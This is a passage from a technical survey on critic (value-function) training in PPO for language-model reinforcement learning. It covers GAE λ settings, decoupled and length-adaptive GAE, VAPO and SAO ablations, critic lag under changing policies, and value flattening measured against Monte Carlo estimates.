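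Many PPO implementations compute the critic's target by adding the old prediction back to the advantage. For a prefix with $D = T - t$ tokens still to come, no discount and a single final reward $R$, the target is

$$\hat{V}_t = \hat{A}_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t) = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{D-1} \lambda^{k-1}\, V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+k}) + \lambda^{D-1} R$$

The weights add up to 1, so the target is a weighted average of the critic's later predictions and the observed reward. In the four-token example from the first section, the critic predicted 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.8. At λ = 0.5, the target for the first prefix is 0.6 if the response succeeds and 0.475 if it fails. At λ = 1, the two targets are 1 and 0.

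At λ = 0.95, the final reward has almost no weight in the early value targets of a response thousands of tokens long. Suppose a critic predicts 0.5 for every prefix of a 10,000-token response, while the policy succeeds only 20% of the time. The early targets are then also 0.5, so the critic's loss there is zero and nothing corrects the error. Only targets near the end give the reward noticeable weight. If each training round fits its targets exactly and each position has its own separate value, the correction moves back about 1/(1 − λ) = 20 tokens per round and takes about 500 rounds to reach the first token. A neural network shares weights across positions, so both corrections and errors can spread faster.

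Yuan and colleagues' second objection is that training treats the targets as constants even though they depend on the critic's weights. This makes the update a "semi-gradient" method, which tends to be unstable. With λ = 1, the target is the observed return, which doesn't depend on the critic, so this problem disappears.

Qi and colleagues compared the two kinds of target in a small experiment on mathematics problems with checked answers. Both runs used λ = 0.99 for the policy's advantages. When the critic's targets also used 0.99, explained variance quickly approached 1, but the training reward and the accuracy on held-out AIME problems were unstable. When the target was the observed reward, explained variance settled at a more plausible level, the training reward was steadier and the policy learned faster.

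The near-perfect score was misleading because Qi and colleagues measured it against the bootstrapped target. Suppose a critic predicts 0.8 for long prompts and 0.2 for short ones, half the prompts are long, and prompt length has nothing to do with success. Far from the end of a response, the bootstrapped targets are also 0.8 and 0.2, so explained variance is 1. If half the responses succeed, the actual outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the critic's errors have a variance of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, so explained variance against those outcomes is 1 − 0.34/0.25 = −0.36. High explained variance is therefore evidence of a good critic only if it is measured against observed returns.

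### Decoupled GAE

Decoupled GAE, the second part of VC-PPO, therefore keeps λ = 1 for the critic's targets and uses a smaller value, 0.95 by default, only for the policy's advantages. Yuan and colleagues argue that noise does less harm to the critic's squared-error training than to the policy gradient.

Lowering λ can greatly reduce the noise in the policy's advantage estimates. If the critic is accurate, its TD errors are uncorrelated, so the variance of the advantage estimate is the sum of their variances, with the error $l$ tokens ahead weighted by $\lambda^{2l}$. If 1,000 tokens remain and every TD error has the same variance, the advantage estimate has 1,000 times that variance at λ = 1 and about 10 times at λ = 0.95.

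Yuan and colleagues tested the choice by varying the policy's λ while keeping the critic's λ at 1, again with verifier rewards and an 8,000-token context.

| Policy's λ | AIME | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 | 48.1 | 11.7 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 | 48.7 | 12.8 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 | 48.3 | 11.4 |
| 1.0 | 29.4 | 46.9 | 8.4 |

Raising λ from 0.99 to 1 lowered the AIME score by 12.5 points, so some bootstrapping helped the policy in this setup. Yuan and colleagues recommend a λ of at least 0.95 but below 1.

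*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model without any bootstrapping, setting λ to 1 for both networks. It used plain PPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Training was stable, and the model outperformed DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, which started from the same base model, on AIME 2024, MATH500 and GPQA Diamond in a tenth of the training steps. Each policy update averaged over 8,192 responses, 64 for each of 128 prompts. Such a large batch reduces noise by itself, which may explain why λ = 1 worked so well.

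The main direct test in preference-based training also supports λ = 1. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models against a learned reward model on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They tried λ = 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and the reward rose with each increase. They argue that a pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its gradients are already fairly steady and bootstrapping adds bias for little benefit. Yuan and colleagues cite this work to support λ = 1 for the critic, but the experiment varied λ for the policy's advantages, where Yuan's group prefers a lower value. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the responses and rewards in this experiment were very different from those in long mathematical reasoning.

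### Can any value function be used without bias?

Yuan and colleagues offer a mathematical justification for decoupling. The prediction $V(s_t)$ that GAE subtracts is a baseline, so it drops out of the expected gradient. They conclude from this that an arbitrary value function adds no bias.

When λ is below 1, the advantage contains the later predictions $V(s_{t+k})$ as well as the baseline $V(s_t)$. The baseline is the same whichever token is chosen at step $t$, but the later predictions depend on that token, so their errors can favor one token over another. Schulman and colleagues make the same distinction.

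For example, suppose the policy samples token A or B with equal probability, then writes one more token and receives its reward. The true chance of success is 0.6 after A and 0.4 after B, but the critic predicts 0.3 and 0.7. The average return assigned to each choice is $(1-\lambda)$ times the critic's prediction plus λ times the true chance of success.

| λ | Average return after A | Average return after B | Favored token |
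|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | B |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.43 | A |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |

Subtracting the same $V(s_t)$ from both columns does not change which token is favored. The policy learns to prefer the better token only if the observed outcome is weighted above two thirds. In a longer response, that weight is $\lambda^{D-1}$. If the critic's average predictions stay at 0.3 and 0.7 until the end, training with λ = 0.99 favors the wrong token when more than 40 tokens follow the choice.

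The bias in the policy's advantage estimates depends on how wrong the critic's predictions are, whichever λ was used to train it. Training the critic on observed returns can make it more accurate, and decoupling the two λ values can then reduce this bias. Qi and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Training was stable with λ = 1 for both networks and unstable with λ = 0.99 for both. After they limited the critic's predictions to the reward range and trained it on observed returns, training with λ = 0.99 for the policy no longer showed the instability.

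### Adapting λ to the length of the response

A fixed λ also treats responses of different lengths differently. GAE waits on average about 1/(1 − λ) tokens before it relies on the critic. At λ = 0.95 this look-ahead is 20 tokens, which is a fifth of a 100-token response but only 0.2% of a 10,000-token one. Yue and colleagues' length-adaptive GAE makes the look-ahead proportional to the response length $l$, with a constant α:

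$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda} = \alpha l \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

The first token's weight on the observed outcome is then

$$\lambda^{\,l-1} = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}\right)^{l-1} \approx e^{-1/\alpha}$$

because $\ln(1-x)$ is close to $-x$ when $x$ is small. The length cancels, so α alone sets this weight. More generally, as Wei and colleagues show, an outcome that lies a fraction $f$ of the response ahead keeps a weight of about $e^{-f/\alpha}$.

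Later systems adopted the formula with much larger values of α. VAPO uses 0.05, BPCO (the training recipe of Qi and colleagues) uses 0.4, and SAO uses 1.5. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced SAO for tool-using agents. All three systems train the critic with λ = 1. The table shows what their settings mean for a 10,000-token response.

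| System | α | λ | Look-ahead in tokens | Outcome's weight at the first token | Halfway | With a tenth left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAPO | 0.05 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 | 0.14 |
| BPCO | 0.4 | 0.99975 | 4,000 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| SAO | 1.5 | 0.99993 | 15,000 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

With VAPO's setting, the reward's weight at the first token is about 2 in a billion. The formula keeps this weight from shrinking further as responses grow, but it is so small that the outcome affects early tokens almost entirely through the critic, which has learned from observed returns which prefixes tend to succeed.

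For responses shorter than 400 tokens, VAPO's λ is below 0.95. At 20 tokens or fewer, the formula gives zero or a negative number, so an implementation needs a lower limit. Wei and colleagues use zero in their control tasks.

Yue and colleagues suggest that a fixed λ causes high bias on long responses even with a perfect critic. This contradicts Schulman and colleagues' result that a perfect critic leaves no bias at any fixed λ, so the case for adapting λ to response length depends on critics being imperfect. Adapting λ can also introduce bias, because a response's length is unknown until it ends and may be related to success, for instance if failed attempts run longer. Successes and failures from the same prefix then receive different values of λ, and their TD errors no longer average out as they would with a fixed λ.

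### What larger values of α suggest about critics

A larger α reduces the influence of the critic's intermediate predictions on the policy. With α = 0.05, the critic supplies nearly all of the signal for most of the response. With α = 1.5, the observed outcome supplies about half or more of the signal at every token, and the critic serves mainly as a baseline.

Qi and colleagues give the most direct evidence for an intermediate λ. In their small mathematics test, a fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 fell after an early peak. Setting λ to 1 avoided this decline but slowed learning. Length-adaptive GAE with α = 0.4 learned faster than λ = 1 and declined less than λ = 0.99.

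Wei and colleagues measured how much heavy bootstrapping distorts the policy gradient in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task in which they could estimate the true gradient from about two million trajectories. They compared the direction of each method's average gradient with that estimate. At α = 0.1 the agreement worsened as training went on, while at 0.5 and 1.5 it worsened less. Across their control tasks, removing bootstrapping altogether changed the score by at most 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1 compared with α = 1.5, so the critic's intermediate predictions added almost nothing at that setting.

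Hou and colleagues do not report a comparison of α values, so their choice of 1.5 is weaker evidence. It is still notable because SAO updates the policy on batches of 128 responses, compared with 512 in VAPO, and the added noise of smaller batches would normally favor more bootstrapping and a smaller α. SAO's responses can run to 128,000 tokens and may come from several earlier versions of the policy, both of which make values harder to predict accurately. The larger α probably reflects lower trust in the critic under these conditions, although Wei and colleagues found that the best amount of bootstrapping also depends on batch size.

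Most of this evidence comes from tasks with automatically checked answers or from simulated control. *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), a report on a ByteDance reasoning model, describes value pretraining, decoupled GAE and length-adaptive GAE in a system that also learns from a reward model on general prompts. It shows that these techniques can be used in mixed training, but it does not show how much they contribute to the part based on learned rewards.

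### VAPO and its ablations

VAPO combines seven changes to PPO. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics without supervised fine-tuning, using a verifier that gave a reward of 1 or 0. The plain PPO baseline initialized its critic from a reward model and used λ = 0.95 for both networks, with learning rates of $10^{-6}$ for the policy and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for the critic. It sampled one response to each of 8,192 prompts per round and divided the responses into batches of 512.

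Three of the changes concern the critic or the way its predictions become advantages:

- Value pretraining trains the critic for 50 steps before the policy starts to change.
- Decoupled GAE gives the critic targets with λ = 1.
- Length-adaptive GAE sets the policy's λ with α = 0.05.

The other four would also work without a critic:

- Clip-higher raises PPO's upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. This gives unlikely tokens more room to become likely and helps to keep the policy's outputs varied.
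- The token-level loss gives every token in a batch equal weight. The baseline first averages over each response, which gives a token in a long response less weight than one in a short response.
- The positive-example loss adds ordinary language-model training on the correct responses, with a weight of 0.1.
- Group sampling draws 16 responses to each of 512 prompts instead of one response to each of 8,192. The total number of responses stays the same.

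Yue and colleagues removed each change in turn and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. They compared the results with those of GRPO, as DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, and DAPO, an extension of GRPO from which VAPO takes clip-higher and the token-level loss. Neither GRPO nor DAPO uses a critic.

| Run | AIME 2024 | Difference from full VAPO |
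|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 | −55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B (GRPO) | 47 | −13 |
| DAPO | 50 | −10 |
| VAPO without value pretraining | 11 | −49 |
| VAPO without decoupled GAE | 33 | −27 |
| VAPO without length-adaptive GAE | 45 | −15 |
| VAPO without clip-higher | 46 | −14 |
| VAPO without the token-level loss | 53 | −7 |
| VAPO without the positive-example loss | 54 | −6 |
| VAPO without group sampling | 55 | −5 |
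| Full VAPO | 60 | 0 |

VAPO reached its score within 5,000 gradient updates and matched DAPO's result in 60% of DAPO's steps. Three repeated runs peaked between 60 and 61, and none crashed.

The three largest drops in score come from removing the changes that concern the critic. Without value pretraining, the responses became very short, as in plain PPO. The individual drops add up to 123 points, more than twice the total gain of 55, so they cannot be read as separate contributions to the final score. Several changes depend on one another. For instance, a good initial critic is of little use if its later targets preserve errors.

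The comparison with DAPO shows more clearly what a working critic adds, because both systems use clip-higher, the token-level loss and several responses per prompt. It is still imperfect because DAPO does not use VAPO's positive-example loss. Without that loss, VAPO scored 54, only 4 points above DAPO. Without length-adaptive GAE, VAPO scored 45, below DAPO. On this evidence, a critic can improve on a strong group baseline, but the margin is modest and depends on how the system uses the critic's predictions.

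Plain PPO's score of 5 is also weak evidence about PPO in general, because Hu and colleagues successfully trained the same base model using PPO with λ = 1 and a critic initialized from the base model instead of a reward model.

Hou and colleagues found that VAPO, though stable in other settings, collapsed after about 90 steps of asynchronous training, in which the policy changes while responses are still being generated. They attribute the collapse to VAPO's clipping rule, which allowed updates from tokens whose probabilities had changed too much.

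### Theoretical objections to VAPO

In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, Shao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) question whether VAPO's success rests on sound principles. They offer no proofs or experiments, so their points are open questions rather than demonstrated faults.

Their main concern is the critic's accuracy. The number of possible partial solutions is enormous, and no bound is known for the error of a neural network that has to value all of them. Even with pretraining and λ = 1 targets, the critic may fail to detect a subtle mistake in an unfamiliar argument. It may also become less accurate on rare but important steps as the policy moves away from them. VAPO is particularly exposed to such errors because its small α makes the policy's advantage estimates depend on the critic for most of each response.

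Shao and colleagues also ask whether $1 - 1/(\alpha l)$ is the best form for λ or only a well-tuned heuristic, and how sensitive the results are to α. Yue and colleagues derive the formula from the assumption that the look-ahead should grow in proportion to length, but they do not show that this minimises the error of the advantages. A rule based on length alone also gives two responses of equal length the same λ, even if the critic is much more accurate on one of them. Later systems use α values of 0.4 and 1.5, which confirms that 0.05 is not a universal setting.

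VAPO's equal weighting of tokens may make the gradient noisier, because a few very long responses can dominate a batch. Its positive-example loss may tie the policy too closely to the first solutions it finds. Shao and colleagues also doubt that existing convergence results for PPO still apply after seven modifications, and warn that the changes could interact badly on other tasks or models. Yue and colleagues' ablations cannot rule this out, because they removed one change at a time and so tested only eight of the 128 possible combinations, all on one model and benchmark.

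## Keeping the critic in step with a changing policy

Training the critic on observed returns keeps its own errors out of its targets, but those returns still depend on the policy that produced them. Every policy update therefore changes the values the critic has to predict. Critic lag is the error that results when the critic still predicts values for an earlier version of the policy. Training usually raises the success rate, so a lagging critic tends to predict values that are too low.

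For example, suppose that at some point in a math problem the policy chooses between methods A and B with equal probability. When the critic was last trained on this prefix, A led to a correct answer 60% of the time and B 40%, so the value was 0.5. The policy has since improved at method B and now succeeds with it 90% of the time. The true value has risen to 0.75, but the critic still predicts 0.5 before the choice, 0.6 after A and 0.4 after B.

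| Choice | True advantage | Average advantage with the stale critic, λ = 1 | Advantage with the stale critic, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

At λ = 1, both advantages are 0.25 too high, but B still leads A by 0.3, so the policy still learns to prefer B, but the stale baseline raises the variance of the gradient estimate for this one choice by 38%. At λ = 0, A leads B, and the policy learns to avoid B, the method it has just mastered. In a response of thousands of tokens, λ = 0.95 gives nearly the same result as λ = 0 if the critic's later predictions are equally out of date.

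Bai and colleagues derive the general formula. Let $e_k$ be the critic's error at position $k$ and $\psi_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$. For a fixed critic and fresh responses, the bias in the policy gradient is

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{t<k} \lambda^{k-t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\psi_t\, e_k\right]$$

The formula gives zero at λ = 1. Below 1, it sums the errors that depend on earlier token choices, such as the error in the example, which is 0 after A and −0.5 after B.

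The result for λ = 1 requires responses from the current policy. If an older policy generated them, the observed returns reflect how that policy finishes a response, and reweighting each token by its own change in probability does not correct this. The result also applies only to the unclipped gradient, because PPO's clipping depends on the sign of the advantage, which a stale value estimate can change.

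### How fast the critic needs to learn

A critic that learns faster than the policy has less lag. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, derive how the required speed depends on λ. They measure lag as the squared distance between the critic's weights and the weights that would be best for the current policy. Their bounds on this distance and on the policy's gradient both contain the factor $1/(1-\rho)$, where

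$$\rho \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\eta}{\beta}\right)^2 \left(1-\lambda^{T-1}\right)^2$$

with no discounting. Here $\eta$ is the policy's step size, $\beta$ is the critic's and $T$ is the number of tokens. The bounds hold only if ρ is below 1. If ρ is 0.8, the factor is 5. Doubling the critic's step size cuts ρ to 0.2 and the factor to 1.25.

The term $1-\lambda^{T-1}$ is the total weight on the critic's later predictions in the first token's advantage. It is close to 1 for a long response at λ = 0.95 and 0 at λ = 1, where ρ is also 0 however slowly the critic learns. A larger critic step size also has a drawback, because the bounds include a term for noise in the critic's updates that grows in proportion to the step size.

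The formula does not determine which ratio to use for a language model, because its unspecified constants depend on the problem and the analysis assumes that the critic can represent the true values exactly. Su and colleagues state that their result does not establish a universal ratio of 5 to 10, and that exceeding their limit does not prove that training will diverge.

They also tested how a slow critic affects clipping in an eight-step toy problem. With 64 updates on each batch, critic error and clipping together caused an average distortion of 0.0020 with a slow critic and 0.0004 with a fast one. With 16 updates, no clipping occurred.

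### Learning rates in practice

Four recent systems use a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for the policy and a higher one for the critic. The last column gives $1-\lambda^{T-1}$ for a long response under each system's setting.

| System | Critic's learning rate | Ratio to the policy's | Weight of the critic's later predictions at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAPO | $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 2 | about 100% |
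| SAO | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | 5 | 49% |
| BPCO | $10^{-5}$ | 10 | 92% |
| T1 | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 15 | 0% |

VAPO uses the same learning-rate ratio as the PPO baseline it builds on, since none of its seven changes involves learning rates. Qi and colleagues took BPCO's ratio from the defaults of their training software. The T1 paper's introduction gives a ratio of 30, which matches the critic's rate divided by a base rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ rather than by the policy's actual rate.

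These ratios do not follow the theory. VAPO relies most on the critic's later predictions and has the smallest ratio, while T1 does not bootstrap and has the largest. The systems also differ in batch size and amount of critic pretraining, so the table cannot show which ratio is best.

Yang and colleagues varied the ratio in their smaller runs. Raising it from 10 to 20 increased the critic's explained variance from −39 to 0.11, but the policy's reward stayed flat with a faster critic.

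Another way to speed up the critic is to update it more often. SAO makes two critic updates for each policy update, so its critic moves roughly ten times as fast as its policy if step sizes are proportional to the learning rates. Both updates use the same batch, so the second adds training but no new information about the current policy. A different approach, covered later, puts a description of the current policy in the critic's prompt.

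### Update order and value clipping

Training the critic on a batch before computing that batch's advantages improves its predictions but makes them invalid as baselines, because the prediction for each prefix then depends on the tokens written after it. Suppose the critic predicted 0.5 for a prefix, and training moves this to 0.7 if the response succeeded or 0.3 if it failed. The advantage at λ = 1 shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3 for the success and from −0.5 to −0.3 for the failure. Bai and colleagues note this exception in their analysis.

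T1 trains the critic first but avoids the problem by saving the critic's predictions beforehand. It uses the saved predictions to compute the policy's advantages and as the reference point for value clipping, so the updates are the same whether the critic is trained first or second. These predictions have a small, fixed lag because the newest responses the critic has been trained on came from the policy version before the one that generated the current batch. T1 uses λ = 1, so this lag mainly adds noise.

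Value clipping limits how quickly the critic can respond to a change. T1 uses a limit of 0.2. If the old prediction is 0.3 and the target is 1, the loss stops pushing the prediction up once it passes 0.5. If a prefix's value rises by 0.6, the critic's prediction therefore needs about three rounds to catch up, unless updates for other prefixes also move it.

The limit was probably loose enough for T1. Each passed test adds 0.05 to the reward, so a prediction can move by the equivalent of four tests per round, while the average reward rose only from 0.250 to about 0.345 over the first 50 steps. Clipping at this level mainly restrains jumps caused by individual noisy outcomes.

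### SAO: one response per prompt in asynchronous training

Critic lag matters more when training is asynchronous. In synchronous training, the policy generates a whole batch before the optimiser updates it, so most of the hardware sits idle while the longest responses finish. The idle time is especially long for agents, whose tasks vary greatly in length. Asynchronous training avoids this wait, but several versions of the policy may then generate parts of the same response.

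Group baselines increase the lag between the training data and the current policy. GRPO cannot compute an advantage until every response to a prompt is complete, so responses that finish early go out of date while the slowest one is still being generated. In Bai and colleagues' asynchronous runs, GRPO's responses lagged furthest behind the current policy, and Li2SAO's lag fell sharply when it used one response per prompt instead of eight.

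SAO, Hou and colleagues' method, uses one response per prompt from the start and trains on it as soon as it is finished. Because SAO has no group of responses to compare, its baseline has to come from a critic. It therefore updates the critic twice per policy update and combines this with several other measures.

SAO changes the clipping rule to handle old data. It stores each token's probability when the token is generated, then divides the current probability by the stored one. In the mathematics runs, SAO excludes tokens from the policy update if this ratio is outside the range 0.7 to 6. PPO would keep some of these tokens, depending on the sign of the advantage. SAO's rule doesn't use the advantage, so errors in the critic cannot change which tokens it excludes.

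After pretraining, SAO also freezes the critic's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. In pilot runs, the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, and most of the excess came from these layers. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Gradients in these expert layers were relatively stable, and SAO still trains them. Hou and colleagues suggest that the pretrained attention can already find the relevant tokens. Freezing it made the critic's gradients smaller and smoother.

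Hou and colleagues pretrain the critic on a larger value corpus, which they call essential, although they report neither its size nor an ablation. The reproduction by Bai and colleagues suggests why it matters. It kept the learning rates, the two updates and the frozen attention but omitted the pretraining, and fast updates alone did not produce an accurate critic quickly. On tool use, the critic's explained variance was only about 0.1 at step 50 and 0.4 at step 200.

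### Skipping text written by the environment

An agent's trajectory alternates between text that the model writes and text that the environment returns, such as the output of a program. Ordinary GAE computes a TD error at every token, including those the policy did not choose. SAO's version, skip-observation GAE, connects the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V_\phi(\text{before the next action's first token}) - V_\phi(\text{before this action's last token})$$

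Suppose the critic predicts 0.5 before the last token of a command. The command runs tests, the output shows that they all passed, and the critic predicts 0.8 before the next action. The command's last token receives a TD error of 0.3, and the recursion passes most of it back to the command's earlier tokens.

Hou and colleagues argue that this filters out randomness in the environment's feedback. Bai and colleagues' analysis shows that the randomness remains in the TD error, because the next value depends on what the tool returned. If a command succeeds only because a server happened to respond, its tokens still get the credit.

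Skipping removes the critic's predictions in the middle of the tool output. It also stops λ from shrinking later TD errors once for every token the environment wrote, which matters when a tool returns thousands of tokens. At λ = 1, skipping would not change the policy's advantages, because the intermediate predictions cancel. SAO's λ is close to 1, so the benefit for the policy is probably modest. Hou and colleagues do not report a run without skipping, although they did find that token-level values worked better than one value per turn.

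### SAO's results and ablations

Hou and colleagues compared SAO with GRPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. The model could call Python in the mathematics runs, and it repaired software in real repositories in the coding runs. Both methods used batches of 128 responses, which GRPO divided into 16 groups of eight.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT, November 2025 | IMOAnswerBench | SWE-Bench Verified |
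|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 | 23.0 |
| GRPO, ordinary clipping | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 | not reported |
| GRPO, SAO's clipping | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 27.0 |
| SAO with only the clipping change | 94.2 | 71.5 | 86.7 | 71.3 | not reported |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 29.8 |

GRPO with ordinary clipping collapsed after about 160 steps, so its row shows the last scores before the collapse. Most of SAO's improvement over this baseline comes from the new clipping rule, which does not need a critic. When both methods use the same clipping, SAO leads by 3.8 to 4.3 points on mathematics and 2.8 points on coding. The lead on AIME is little more than one of its 30 problems, but SAO is ahead on all five benchmarks.

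The row for SAO with only the clipping change apparently refers to single-response training without the improvements to the critic. If so, replacing the group with an ordinary critic gained only 0.7 to 2.7 points, and most of the remaining gain came from training the critic better. The timing fits this reading, because SAO and GRPO with the same clipping performed similarly until about step 400, which is also about when SAO's critic began to have clearly higher explained variance than a critic updated once per batch.

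| Variant | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| All critic parameters trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Running-mean baseline in place of the critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

Updating the critic once instead of twice lowered the score by 5.0 points on BeyondAIME but only 2.3 on AIME. Training all the critic's parameters lowered it by 6.7 points on AIME but only 0.3 on BeyondAIME. Hou and colleagues averaged each score over several evaluation runs but do not report repeated training runs, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of this inconsistency.

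The running-mean baseline replaces the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt. The model trained this way finished slightly below the starting model on AIME and only 2 points above it on BeyondAIME. The average has a severe lag too, because each prompt contributes one response per visit and the eight rewards can therefore come from policies many updates apart. It also gives every token in a response the same baseline.

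Bai and colleagues did not reproduce this consistent lead. Their version scored slightly below GRPO on single-turn mathematics and slightly above it on tool use. They suggest that a token-level critic helps more when a response contains separate tool calls whose effects the critic can distinguish. Their model was much smaller, and their GRPO runs used a different clipping rule from SAO's.

### Changing rewards and use in GLM-5.2

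Values also go out of date when the reward changes. Hou and colleagues simulated this with a writing task in which the system prompt tells the model to choose one of several styles. GLM-4.7, another language model, gives each response a reward of 1 only if both its quality and its style are acceptable. The rewarded style changes twice during training, from cute to chuunibyou (the grandiose manner of a teenager who claims secret powers) and then to classical.

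SAO adapted quickly to the new style after each change. The comparison method, which used the average of the last 128 rewards as its baseline, recovered more slowly and reached lower rewards. Hou and colleagues attribute this to old rewards remaining in the average. The test does not isolate the speed of adaptation, because the critic, unlike the running average, also assigns different values to different prompts and prefixes. Comparing critics that learn at different speeds could separate the two effects.

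Hou and colleagues report that they also used SAO in the agentic reinforcement learning of a much larger model, GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token. This shows that single-response training with a critic is practical at that scale. They do not describe the critic's settings or compare the run with a group baseline, so the evidence that SAO improves on GRPO comes from the smaller models. They also caution that their findings may not apply to preference-based training without agents, or to tasks with shorter responses and more frequent rewards.

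## How well critics track value changes within a response

A critic whose estimates stay current as the policy changes can still fail to show which steps in a response mattered. It may distinguish responses that will probably succeed from those that will probably fail, yet miss where the chance of success rose or fell within a response. Useful token-level credit requires detecting these changes, because a token's advantage is the change in value it causes.

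The usual measures of critic quality can miss this difference. Suppose a policy succeeds on 90% of attempts at easy prompts and 10% at hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A critic that predicts 0.9 throughout every response to an easy prompt and 0.1 throughout every response to a hard one has an explained variance of 0.64 and an AUC of 0.90. Yet its predictions give no information about individual steps. At λ = 1, it gives all tokens in a response the same advantage, as a group baseline does. At λ = 0, every token except the last has an advantage of zero.

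### Testing predicted changes against Monte Carlo values

A direct test needs reference values at several positions in the same response. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on Qwen3-8B-Base, an eight-billion-parameter model that they trained with PPO on mathematics problems with checked answers. At each of five checkpoints, the policy generated 512 responses to 64 training prompts. Wang and colleagues estimated the Monte Carlo value at nine positions in each response, from 10% to 90% of its length, using 128 continuations per position. They then measured sign accuracy, the share of moves between neighboring positions in which the critic's prediction changed in the same direction as the Monte Carlo value. Guessing gives about 50%.

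The standard critic's sign accuracy was 50.34% at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one response, when the policy generated the false statement that an equation had only one solution, the Monte Carlo value fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

Sampling noise limits what this test can detect. For a prefix with a true value of 0.5, the average of 128 continuations has a standard error of 0.044, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 0.0625. A true change of 0.05 can therefore easily be measured with the wrong sign. If the true change equals one standard error, even a perfect critic would match the measured sign only about 84% of the time. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis using only changes larger than one standard error. The positions are also far apart, at 500 tokens in a 5,000-token response, so the test provides little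 evidence about single tokens.

A critic can score below 50% without having learned to prefer bad steps. The true value stays the same on average as the policy writes, because the current value already averages over all possible next tokens. But there can be many small rises and a few large drops, particularly when the policy usually succeeds. A critic whose predictions drift slightly downwards would then have the wrong sign in most intervals.

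A separate team, Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), found the same gap between ranking prefixes from different responses and tracking value changes within a response. In *Privy to the Foil*, they estimated the value of each prefix from 256 continuations, again on mathematics with checked answers. Near the end of the responses, a PPO critic ranked prefixes from successful responses above those from failed ones about 78% of the time. But the correlation between predicted and Monte Carlo value changes was near zero for steps that analyse the problem or carry out a calculation, which made up about 90% of the steps tested. Kazemnejad and colleagues had earlier found that value networks are also poor at ranking alternative next steps.

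### Value flattening

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with a pass-or-fail reward and compared the critic's values with Monte Carlo estimates at every 5% of a response. They sampled 128 to 256 continuations at each position, stopping once the estimate was precise enough. The Monte Carlo estimates often changed sharply between positions, while the critic's predicted changes stayed close to zero, a failure they call value flattening. It occurred in correct and incorrect responses and at several stages of training.

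As training continued, the critic's predictions varied less within each response, but it became better at separating successful responses from failed ones. Measures based on whole responses would therefore have shown the critic improving.

Li and colleagues then tested a critic on FrozenLake, a grid puzzle in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so the value of a cell is the probability of reaching the goal from it. When they enlarged the grid but kept the training settings fixed, the critic's predictions changed less from cell to cell and were further from the true values, which shows that flattening is not unique to language models.

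Critics in earlier work on control tasks had a related weakness. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) found that value networks for a simulated walking robot closely fitted their training targets, which included the networks' own earlier predictions, but differed from the true values by about 50%. Li and colleagues used λ = 1, which removes such predictions from the targets, so bootstrapping cannot explain the flattening they observed.

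### Does the squared-error loss cause flattening?

With λ = 1 and a single final reward $R$, every position in a response has the same target. Let $v_t$ be the critic's prediction at position $t$ and $\bar v$ the average prediction over the response. Li and colleagues split the loss into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The first term is the error of the average prediction. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalises any variation. For example, if a successful response has predictions of 0.2 and 0.8, the first term is 0.25 and the second is 0.09, so the loss is 0.34. Two predictions of 0.5 have the same mean but no variance, so their loss is lower, at 0.25, even if the true values are 0.2 and 0.8.

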